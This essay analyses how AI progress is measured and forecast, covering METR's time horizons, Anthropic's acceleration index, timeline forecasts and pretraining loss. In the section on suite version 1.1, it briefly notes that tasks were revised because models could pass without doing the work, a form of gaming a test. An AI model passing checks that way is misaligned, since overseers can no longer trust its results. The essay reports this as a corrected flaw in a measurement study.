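| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | Interval | Upper bound ÷ estimate | Estimate ÷ lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
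| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.1 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.1 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 1.1 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.0 | 4.8 hours | 1.8–21 hours | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.1 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.1 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | 3.4 | 1.9 |

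The lower bounds hardly moved. The suite had plenty of tasks that take between a few minutes and eight hours, and a model with a three-hour horizon would fail many of the longer ones. If Opus 4.6 solves most of them, its horizon can't be that short. To show that its horizon isn't 60 hours, METR would need to see it fail on tasks of 20, 40 or 80 hours, and the suite had almost none. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes the problem this way and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

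METR calculates the intervals by redrawing the tasks at random many times, with some tasks appearing twice and others not at all, and refitting the curve each time. Any given task is missing from about 37% of the redraws. Suppose that a model's estimated horizon is kept down only by two very long tasks that it failed. If the omissions are independent, both tasks are missing from about one redraw in seven, and in those redraws the curve can cross 50% at almost any length beyond the longest remaining task.

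A strong model's fitted horizon also depends on β in a way that a weaker model's does not. The next table shows the horizon implied by each of three values of β for a model whose success rate on eight-hour tasks is known exactly.

| Success on eight-hour tasks | β = 0.6 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 60% | 13 hours | 16 hours | 20 hours |
| 70% | 21 hours | 35 hours | 57 hours |
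| 80% | 40 hours | 88 hours | 197 hours |

A model that succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks has a horizon of eight hours, whatever the slope of its fitted curve, β. If it succeeds 80% of the time on those tasks, its estimated horizon ranges from one working week to five, depending on β. With so few long tasks, β is estimated mostly from the short and medium ones. A model that fails a few ten-minute tasks, perhaps because the tasks are faulty, gets a flatter curve, which can raise its estimated horizon. The shortage of long tasks also makes technical choices in the fitting matter more. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. Such a penalty has the most influence when the data don't determine the curve's shape.

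For a forecaster, the trouble is that these are the points at the end of the line. GPT-5 came out eight months before Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview's horizon was 16 hours, the doubling time between the two was 3.7 months. It was 6.4 months if the horizon was 8.5 hours, and 2.0 months if it was 55 hours. So the same measurement is compatible with a return to nearly the original seven-month trend and with the fastest growth ever recorded. (The true uncertainty about the slope is probably somewhat smaller, because both models attempted the same tasks and some errors affect both estimates alike.)

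A saturated suite can also produce a false plateau. If horizons double every 3.6 months from 16 hours in April 2026, they reach 35 hours in August and 75 hours in December. A suite that can't measure beyond 16 hours would return "at least 16 hours" all three times, and plotting each result as exactly 16 would make growth appear to stop. Entering them as lower limits avoids this error and leaves the slope after April open. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Its page also listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without an estimate. METR says that its capacity is limited and that its results shouldn't be treated as a complete record of the most capable models, so a missing estimate isn't evidence of a slowdown either.

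### Version 1.1

In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR warned that most of its tasks took people eight hours or less and that frontier models could already complete many of them. For version 1.1 of the suite, released in January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could pass without doing the work. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

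The new long tasks narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, as METR wanted. Its upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But a month later, METR described the larger suite as nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report*. The interval for Opus 4.6, released that same month, was wider than the one for Opus 4.5 had been on the old suite.

The new tasks also changed the trend. The table gives the doubling time for models released since each of three dates, with the yearly growth that the newer figure implies.

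| Models included | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth in a year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row is the same in both versions largely because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so both lines use the old estimates for those models at the early end. From 2023 onwards the new tasks made progress look faster, since the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose. Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, the same two models on both suites, the horizon doubled 4.7 times on the old suite and 5.9 times on the new one.

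METR switched its testing software at the same time to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The switch explains little of the difference. On the old tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes with the old software and 270 minutes with Inspect, although GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software.

METR's explanation is that the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it selected them without a rigid rule. It notes that the new doubling time lies within the old interval, but that this is less reassuring than it sounds. The interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and most tasks were the same in both versions.

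The starting date matters more than the version. The yearly growth in the bottom row is nearly five times that in the top row, and all three rows come from the same set of measurements. Epoch AI's comparison of curves favoured separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models on this measure too, which is a reason to prefer the later dates. But the later dates leave fewer models to fit, and a larger share of them are near the end of the suite.

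### The update of November 2026

On 20 November METR published a larger revision. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days), or tenfold growth in a year. That is longer than the 89 days METR found for models since 2024 and shorter than the 131 days for models since 2023. The new fit uses different tasks and newer models, so the difference from either figure is not evidence that the pace of progress has changed.

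Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. Longer tasks restore the failures needed to fit a logistic curve, but they are very expensive to time. One attempt at a 160-hour task takes a skilled engineer about a month, and METR would want several attempts at each task, including failed ones. Of the 31 long tasks in version 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 and used estimates for the other 26, and tasks several times longer can only increase this reliance on estimates.

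Kinniment and colleagues also present their own capability index, the MCI. Using an index like Epoch AI's saves the expense of timing people, but the results are no longer in familiar units of time. Readers have to translate a forecast gain of ten index points into something else before they can tell what the model will be able to do.

The open-ended tasks gave weaker results. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the designs useful. METR rated the designs of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did less well than people.

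Nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal ratings, because nobody knows how far apart the ratings are, and the researchers who give them may change their standards as they see better work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the attempt and was not surprised that models fell short. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore describes growth on work that somebody can check, and METR has no comparable figure for work that depends on judgment.

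### Clean tasks and a 50% success rate

Critics of the time horizon have long pointed to the gap between the two kinds of work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the tasks contrived and argues that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers. Much of his evidence comes from METR itself. The original paper lists ways its tasks differ from real ones: a program can score all of them, none involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for a single mistake.

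METR accepts much of this criticism. It says that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, that agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original suite, and that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when an automatic check does. It compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, since someone who already knows the project would need less time. METR still defends the trend, because its follow-up work in other domains found similar exponential growth despite very different horizons.

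That distinction matters to a forecaster because tasks that are too easy by a constant factor would leave the doubling time correct. But the defence depends on messy work improving at the same rate as clean work. Clean work is better suited to reinforcement learning, which is a reason to expect the rates to differ, and the record on the evaluation-design task is too short to show whether they do. Success rates on the two kinds of work certainly differ a lot. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's suite, a model with a 16-hour horizon and the same β as Opus 4.5 would complete about 73% of three-hour tasks.

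Witkin also objects to the 50% threshold because employers rarely want work that is wrong half the time. Horizons at 80% are much shorter, although he accepts that they have grown at a similar rate. METR cites this similarity to explain why it expects a comparable trend at higher success rates, but the growth rates match better over several years than from one model to the next. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. A forecast of the 50% horizon can therefore be right even if the new model is no more reliable than its predecessor.

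METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Extending the curve from the first Opus 4.5 estimates to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which can't sensibly describe a model that often completes tasks of several hours. At 99%, one faulty task in a hundred is enough to put the threshold out of reach, so the result would depend more on the quality of the suite than on the model.

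### Errors in the human times

Witkin's other main criticism is that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its own peers. METR says most of its contractors attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are presumably faster than the average programmer, so their times make tasks look shorter and horizons lower than an average programmer's times would. But they also lack the background knowledge of someone who works on the project every day, which lengthens their times and raises the horizons. METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need.

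The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) measured how much such errors could matter. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, even if only one or two people finished the task or the time was only estimated. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the intervals on models' horizons by 14%. Counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28–47%, as expected, because people who give up on a task would have needed longer than those who finished it. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

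The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because an error that multiplies all human times by a factor c also multiplies every horizon by c, which shifts the trend up or down on a log scale without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the error factor grows or shrinks with task length. If the true time is proportional to the recorded time raised to a power γ, each doubling of recorded time is γ doublings of true time, so the trend's true doubling time is the measured one divided by γ.

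ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias of this kind that the available data can't test. METR's software contractors, for instance, had more experience than the others. If the people who did the 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-minute tasks, the tasks would span about 11 doublings instead of the measured ten, and γ would be 1.1. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 3.3 months, a modest correction that would mean METR had underestimated the pace. The estimated times for the longest tasks are a bigger worry, since experts could easily misjudge a 100-hour task by more than a one-hour task, and nobody knows in which direction.

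Even if human completion times were measured perfectly, multiplying a task's length by the same factor need not add the same difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the log of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and rose close to linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's version also predicted held-out results better than METR's curve.

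Lee puts GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1's at 40 minutes in December 2024. Models crossed most of the flat stretch of the curve between those dates. The horizon doubled about every six months in that period, when a doubling took unusually little extra capability. From o1 to Mythos Preview it doubled about every three and a half months, even though doublings were harder on that part of the scale. If Fithian is right, plain time horizons understate the recent acceleration. However, the straight part of the curve is based on very few tasks longer than 16 hours, and a forecast of month-long tasks assumes that it continues.

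An error in the doubling time could shift the original forecast of a month-long horizon more than an error in the 16-hour estimate. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. Starting from Mythos Preview in April 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives a month-long horizon in about April 2027. If the 16-hour estimate were wrong by a factor of 2.3, that date would move by a little over four months. If the doubling time went back to seven months, the date would be almost a year later.

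## Anthropic's internal index: how much faster is progress in 2026?

Epoch AI and METR mostly test models that are already public. Anthropic also has scores for models it hasn't released, so its data can show a change of pace some months earlier. The company published an estimate of its own acceleration in April 2026. METR then worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and published an independent estimate in November, which found that progress was about twice as fast as before.

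### How Anthropic measures a change of pace

Anthropic's version of the ECI, the AECI, combines outside benchmarks with the company's own, so its scores are not directly comparable with public ones. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that he could not get a clear explanation of the difference between the two indices. His best guess is that the AECI contains more programming and agent tasks, while mathematics matters more at the top of the public index. Unlike pretraining loss, which is measured before a model's later training, both indices describe finished models.

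To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits a trend to the models that set a company record, lets the slope change at a chosen model, and calculates the ratio of the two slopes. The ratio also matters for company policy, because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

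A slope ratio doesn't depend on an index's scale, so it would also be unaffected by a possible mistake in how Anthropic scaled its index. Todd was told that Anthropic had set the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, but the public index gives that value to the June version, and Epoch AI scores the October version at 134.3. If Anthropic kept GPT-5 at 150, a 15.7-point gap on the public index would become a 20-point gap on Anthropic's. Gains would then look 27% larger than they should, and scores above 150 would be too high.

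### Mythos Preview and the choice of break

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave slopes for more than one break date. Two of these slopes show how much the choice of date matters.

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

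The earlier slopes are almost identical, so the disagreement comes entirely from the later ones. After Opus 4.6 there was only one new record, Mythos Preview itself, and it came two months later. Suppose that a model lies J points above an old trend with slope β, and that it appeared Δ years after the break. A line from the break to that model gives a slope ratio of

r = 1 + J/(βΔ)

Anthropic supplied values for J and β in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. A line through eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year (β), and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it (J), or about five months ahead. The formula gives a ratio of 3.6 if the break came two months before Mythos Preview, 2.2 if it came at Opus 4.5, and 1.4 if it came a year before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's own ratios differ somewhat because it used a slightly different older trend, and because a line that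 starts at Opus 4.5 also has to pass near Opus 4.6. The score of one model can therefore support almost any ratio above 1, depending on the date chosen for the break. General tests for unknown break dates help only when there are more models after the break.

Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored only 1.0 point above the old trend. It had no direct effect on the ratio because Anthropic counts only models that set a record. That rule is reasonable for tracking the best model, but in a sample this small it keeps an unusually good result and drops an ordinary one that follows.

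A jump in level and a change in slope fit the April data equally well. Later data can test for a jump, because its effect on the ratio fades over time. If later models had stayed 5.8 points above the old line, the ratio measured from Opus 4.5 would have fallen to about 1.5 by October.

Anthropic did not think that AI had caused the improvement in April. It interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, although it said it could not publish the details. Staff who answered an informal poll estimated that their own productivity had increased about fourfold. Anthropic estimated that this would make overall progress less than twice as fast, because research also needs compute to test ideas.

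### The same model on the public scale

Outside estimates made Mythos Preview look much less exceptional. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus cites a graph by the writer Ramez Naam that puts the model close to the trend of the public index. Todd reports an outside estimate of about 161, which would put the model only about a month ahead of the line Epoch AI fitted in September. That line passes through roughly 160 on the day Anthropic announced the model. Todd says 161 is probably a little too high because of the mistake with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Undoing the whole stretch would lower it to about 159.

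Naam made these estimates by converting Anthropic's numbers to the public scale, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Todd's essay. Epoch AI had not published a score for the model, so the estimates are not a second measurement. Stretching or shifting a whole series can't remove a bend from it, so the conversion doesn't explain why the two graphs differ. They differ because Naam compared the model with those of OpenAI and Google, while Anthropic compared it with earlier Claude models. Both graphs can be right if Anthropic had been behind and was catching up, which Todd considers one of the likelier explanations.

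### METR's estimate

By autumn Anthropic had more models to include in the fit. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The next figure came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

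METR estimated that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering evidence it could not publish, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

The statistical interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its analysis choices and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

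Public scores allow a rough check without Anthropic's internal data. The next table uses only three dates: June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out; November 2025; and November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 came out.

| Public ECI | June 2024 | November 2025 | November 2026 | Earlier pace (points a year) | Later pace (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best model | 130.0 | 150.0 | 174 | 14 | 25 | 1.8 |
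| Best model from any developer | 130.0 | 153.1 | 174 | 16 | 21 | 1.3 |

Both ratios are close to METR's figures of 1.9 and 1.4. In the public data, Anthropic's ratio is higher because it includes some catching up. Anthropic led in June 2024, was three points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and led again a year later. A forecaster interested in the whole field should therefore start nearer 1.4 than 1.9. Neither ratio in the table is precise, since a few points of error in the middle score would change it a lot, and Fable 5.2 was at the top of the range that Epoch AI's trend predicted.

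### What the unreleased models add

METR's ratio is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR had scores for newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three from 2026, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. METR also had one unreleased model from 2022. The three 2026 models are at the end of the series, where each point has the most influence on the slope.

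They also help to separate a jump from a change in slope. thezvi argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out. A pure jump implies a ratio of about 1.5 for October, which is at the very bottom of METR's interval. A jump combined with a smaller change in slope remains possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. Starting the faster slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview gave a slope 1.69 times the old one.

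The choice affects the following year's forecast. Extending METR's trend from October 2026 adds about 29 points in a year, which at a ratio of 1.9 implies an older pace of about 15. dprkay's slope, 1.63 times the older pace, adds about 25 points, and a jump followed by a return to the older pace adds about 15.

Leaving out unreleased models can bias the ratio downwards. A constant delay between training and release shifts the public trend to the right without changing its slope, but a growing delay makes it flatter than the true trend. If the delay grew by five or six weeks over the year, the public models would show less than eleven months of progress in twelve, and a true ratio of 1.9 would look like 1.7.

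Including unreleased models can bias the estimate upwards. If an analyst dates released models by their announcement and unreleased ones by the end of training, the newest points come too early. A two-month difference would fit twelve months of progress into ten and raise the later slope by a fifth. An analyst also needs unreleased models from both periods, since a company's best internal model was ahead of its public ones in 2024 too. METR's data include three unreleased models from 2026 and one from 2022, so they cover recent unreleased models much more fully than earlier ones.

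dprkay notes that two internal models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or three weeks of progress at the new pace. Much of the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 therefore probably depends on the final version of Model 3 and on Model 4.

### Why faster compute growth is not the cause

Each tenfold increase in training compute adds about the same amount of capability, so compute could steepen the trend only by growing faster than before. METR had figures for the compute used in each kind of training and is confident that compute growth had not sped up.

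The equation that Ho and colleagues fitted to the public index makes the same conclusion plausible without any internal data. At their central estimates, fivefold growth in compute and better algorithms together add 0.57 capability units a year. A pace 1.9 times as fast would add 1.08. If algorithms still contributed 0.30, compute would have to supply the other 0.78, and

exp(0.78/0.168) ≈ 100

so compute would have to grow about a hundredfold a year instead of fivefold. With the lower estimate of k from LLaMA 3.1, the required growth is even faster.

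An unusually large training run could still have caused a jump. Todd notes that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it is about five times as large. Five times the expected training compute would add 0.27 units, or about 6 points on the public index, close to the 5.8 points by which the model beat Anthropic's old trend. dprkay points out that METR's statement about compute may refer only to the change in slope, in which case it does not rule out such a jump. But a single large run cannot explain continued rapid gains through October.

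### AI's share of the acceleration

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, a figure based on judgment rather than a statistical model. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR reached its view by ruling out faster compute growth and then comparing the remaining acceleration with what researchers said about their use of AI. It thinks other causes mattered a lot in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

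The evidence on researchers' productivity is plentiful but hard to interpret. By October, Anthropic employees who answered informal Slack polls estimated that the latest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them quickly, and because faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. Kwa (2026) started instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before, he calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, but others at METR disagree with him.

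Turning productivity into progress adds another uncertainty. A common simplification is that

progress multiplier = (output multiplier)^ε

where ε is below 1 because research also needs compute. Todd cites an estimate that 1.6 times the output gives about 1.2 times the progress, which implies an ε of 0.39. In April Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take about ten times the fourfold gain in its survey, and a fortyfold gain that only doubles progress implies an ε of 0.19. Applied to the twelvefold answer from October, the first value gives a speed-up of 2.6 and the second gives 1.6. Even a perfectly accurate survey would not settle AI's share while estimates of ε differ this much.

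There are also causes unrelated to AI. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted by METR mentioned hiring as a main factor. Another preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, which is labeled only as a factor other than AI. The evidence seems strong enough to say that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but too weak to distinguish a share of 80% from one of 50%.

### Checkable tasks, a slow baseline and redactions

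METR lists reasons why its estimate may be too high. The AECI covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and progress on broader work may not have sped up as much. Developers may also have fitted their models too closely to the benchmarks. Finally, Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The public scores suggest this, since Anthropic's best model gained 14 points a year up to November 2025 while the best from any developer gained 16. If Anthropic's earlier pace had been 20% faster, the ratio would be about 1.6 instead of 1.9.

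However, METR's baseline begins in March 2024, about when the pace of progress on the public index roughly doubled. The 2026 acceleration therefore mostly adds to an already fast pace. METR also thinks its estimate could be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the AECI has at times understated growth in real-world impact. According to Bot Mutiny, many of the benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes the newest scores less informative.

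Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which is the largest obstacle for readers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it hard to say by how much.

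METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Its staff did not all agree, and much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Outsiders can compare the 1.9 with public scores, as in the table above, but they have no similar way to check the 80%.

The result was still high enough to matter for Anthropic's safety threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the review or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based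 on the progress it expected from future models. The policy compares progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate, so if the baseline for METR's ratio was slow, the threshold would be harder to reach than the ratio suggests.

### The AI Futures Project's new forecasts

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project used it to shorten its forecasts sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the most aggressive in the group, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All the authors now expect it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI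 will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They began by estimating how much AI alone had sped up progress. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase on a log scale, AI alone sped it up by a factor of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7, the figure they use. The same calculation gives very different answers for other values in METR's range.

| Total speed-up | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% | AI's share 100% |
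|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3 |

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to forecast the arrival date.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend researchers' self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
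| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only simulations with a 1.7-fold AI speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The last method uses the group's full model, which simulates many futures with different assumptions about how automation affects research. Lifland and colleagues discarded the simulations that did not match a speed-up of 1.7. In the remaining ones, AI was already quite good at research and kept accelerating its own development, so the date came early. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because this excluded many of the futures with the fastest growth.

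The most important assumption is that AI itself now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. If human research caused most of the acceleration, the trend is still steeper, but better models would not necessarily make it steeper again. The figure also affects the simpler research-taste method, because the authors use the filtered simulations to decide which settings for it are plausible. That method doesn't depend on further acceleration from automation, but it does depend on the recent pace lasting.

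Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their own model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Filtering on 1.7 treats METR's rough estimate almost as if it were exact. Suppose instead that a forecaster had expected about 1.25, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more, and reads METR's 1.3-to-3 range as an 80% interval. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, that range becomes 1.2 to 2.4. Combining this range with the earlier expectation, assuming bell-shaped uncertainty on a log scale, gives an AI speed-up of about 1.4. This would still be a large update, but much smaller than accepting 1.7 outright.

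The surprise may instead show that the old model was wrong, in which case its prediction deserves little weight. thezvi takes this view, arguing that people who were surprised by METR's result had misjudged the earlier evidence. Lifland and colleagues examined possible faults in their model but could not reach strong conclusions about which was responsible.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts of this kind overestimate what AI can do in real research. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, so his argument challenges the inference from benchmark gains to automated research more than it challenges METR's ratio.

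Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say that the modelling may contain errors, though they think errors are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. They also note that researchers may overstate their own productivity. Cotra goes further than their simplest extrapolation and considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, with each speed-up bringing the next one sooner. A naive calculation then gives superintelligence within a year. That result requires compute, data and new ideas all to keep pace. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and is not confident in that conclusion.

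## Pretraining loss as a yardstick: the OpenAI and Anthropic data of late 2026

Within a month of METR's report, OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining loss, which developers normally keep secret. They measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it can help distinguish gains from pretraining and gains from reinforcement learning, which a capability index combines. Forecasts of the finished model's capabilities based on pretraining loss have sometimes been wrong by more than a year of progress.

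### What loss measures

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. To measure the loss, a developer runs the model on held-out text and averages the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens)

N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e^L, so OpenAI's "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, meaning the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

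Pretraining loss avoids some of the problems with benchmarks. Ordinary text has no answer key that could be wrong, and a model gets partial credit for every token, so small improvements show up. Loss also falls smoothly with compute, which makes it possible to forecast. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a public test of such a forecast. The Marin team, which trains models in the open, predicted a loss of 2.252 for a run of 10²³ operations before starting it, and the finished model's loss was lower.

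### OpenAI's curve

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. He thinks pretraining creates most of a model's abilities, and later techniques such as reinforcement learning bring them out. He expects loss to stay informative as benchmarks are replaced. It would make little sense, for example, to run GPT-2 on most modern tests.

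GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The loss then stayed nearly flat for almost three years. thezvi points out that GPT-5.2's loss differed little from GPT-4's, and that the loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. By November 2026 it was 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. While the loss was flat, the public ECI rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5, so anyone tracking only the loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

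A forecast of the loss itself would also have failed. From GPT-4 to o3, released in April 2025, the loss fell by about 0.004 a year. Extending that trend to November 2026 gives 0.90, far above the actual 0.761. Starting from GPT-3.5 at ChatGPT's launch gives a steeper fall of about 0.037 a year, but still predicts 0.84. Loss may fall smoothly as compute increases, but its path over time depends on when a developer trains a bigger model or finds a better recipe. Pachocki attributes the steep fall of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation.

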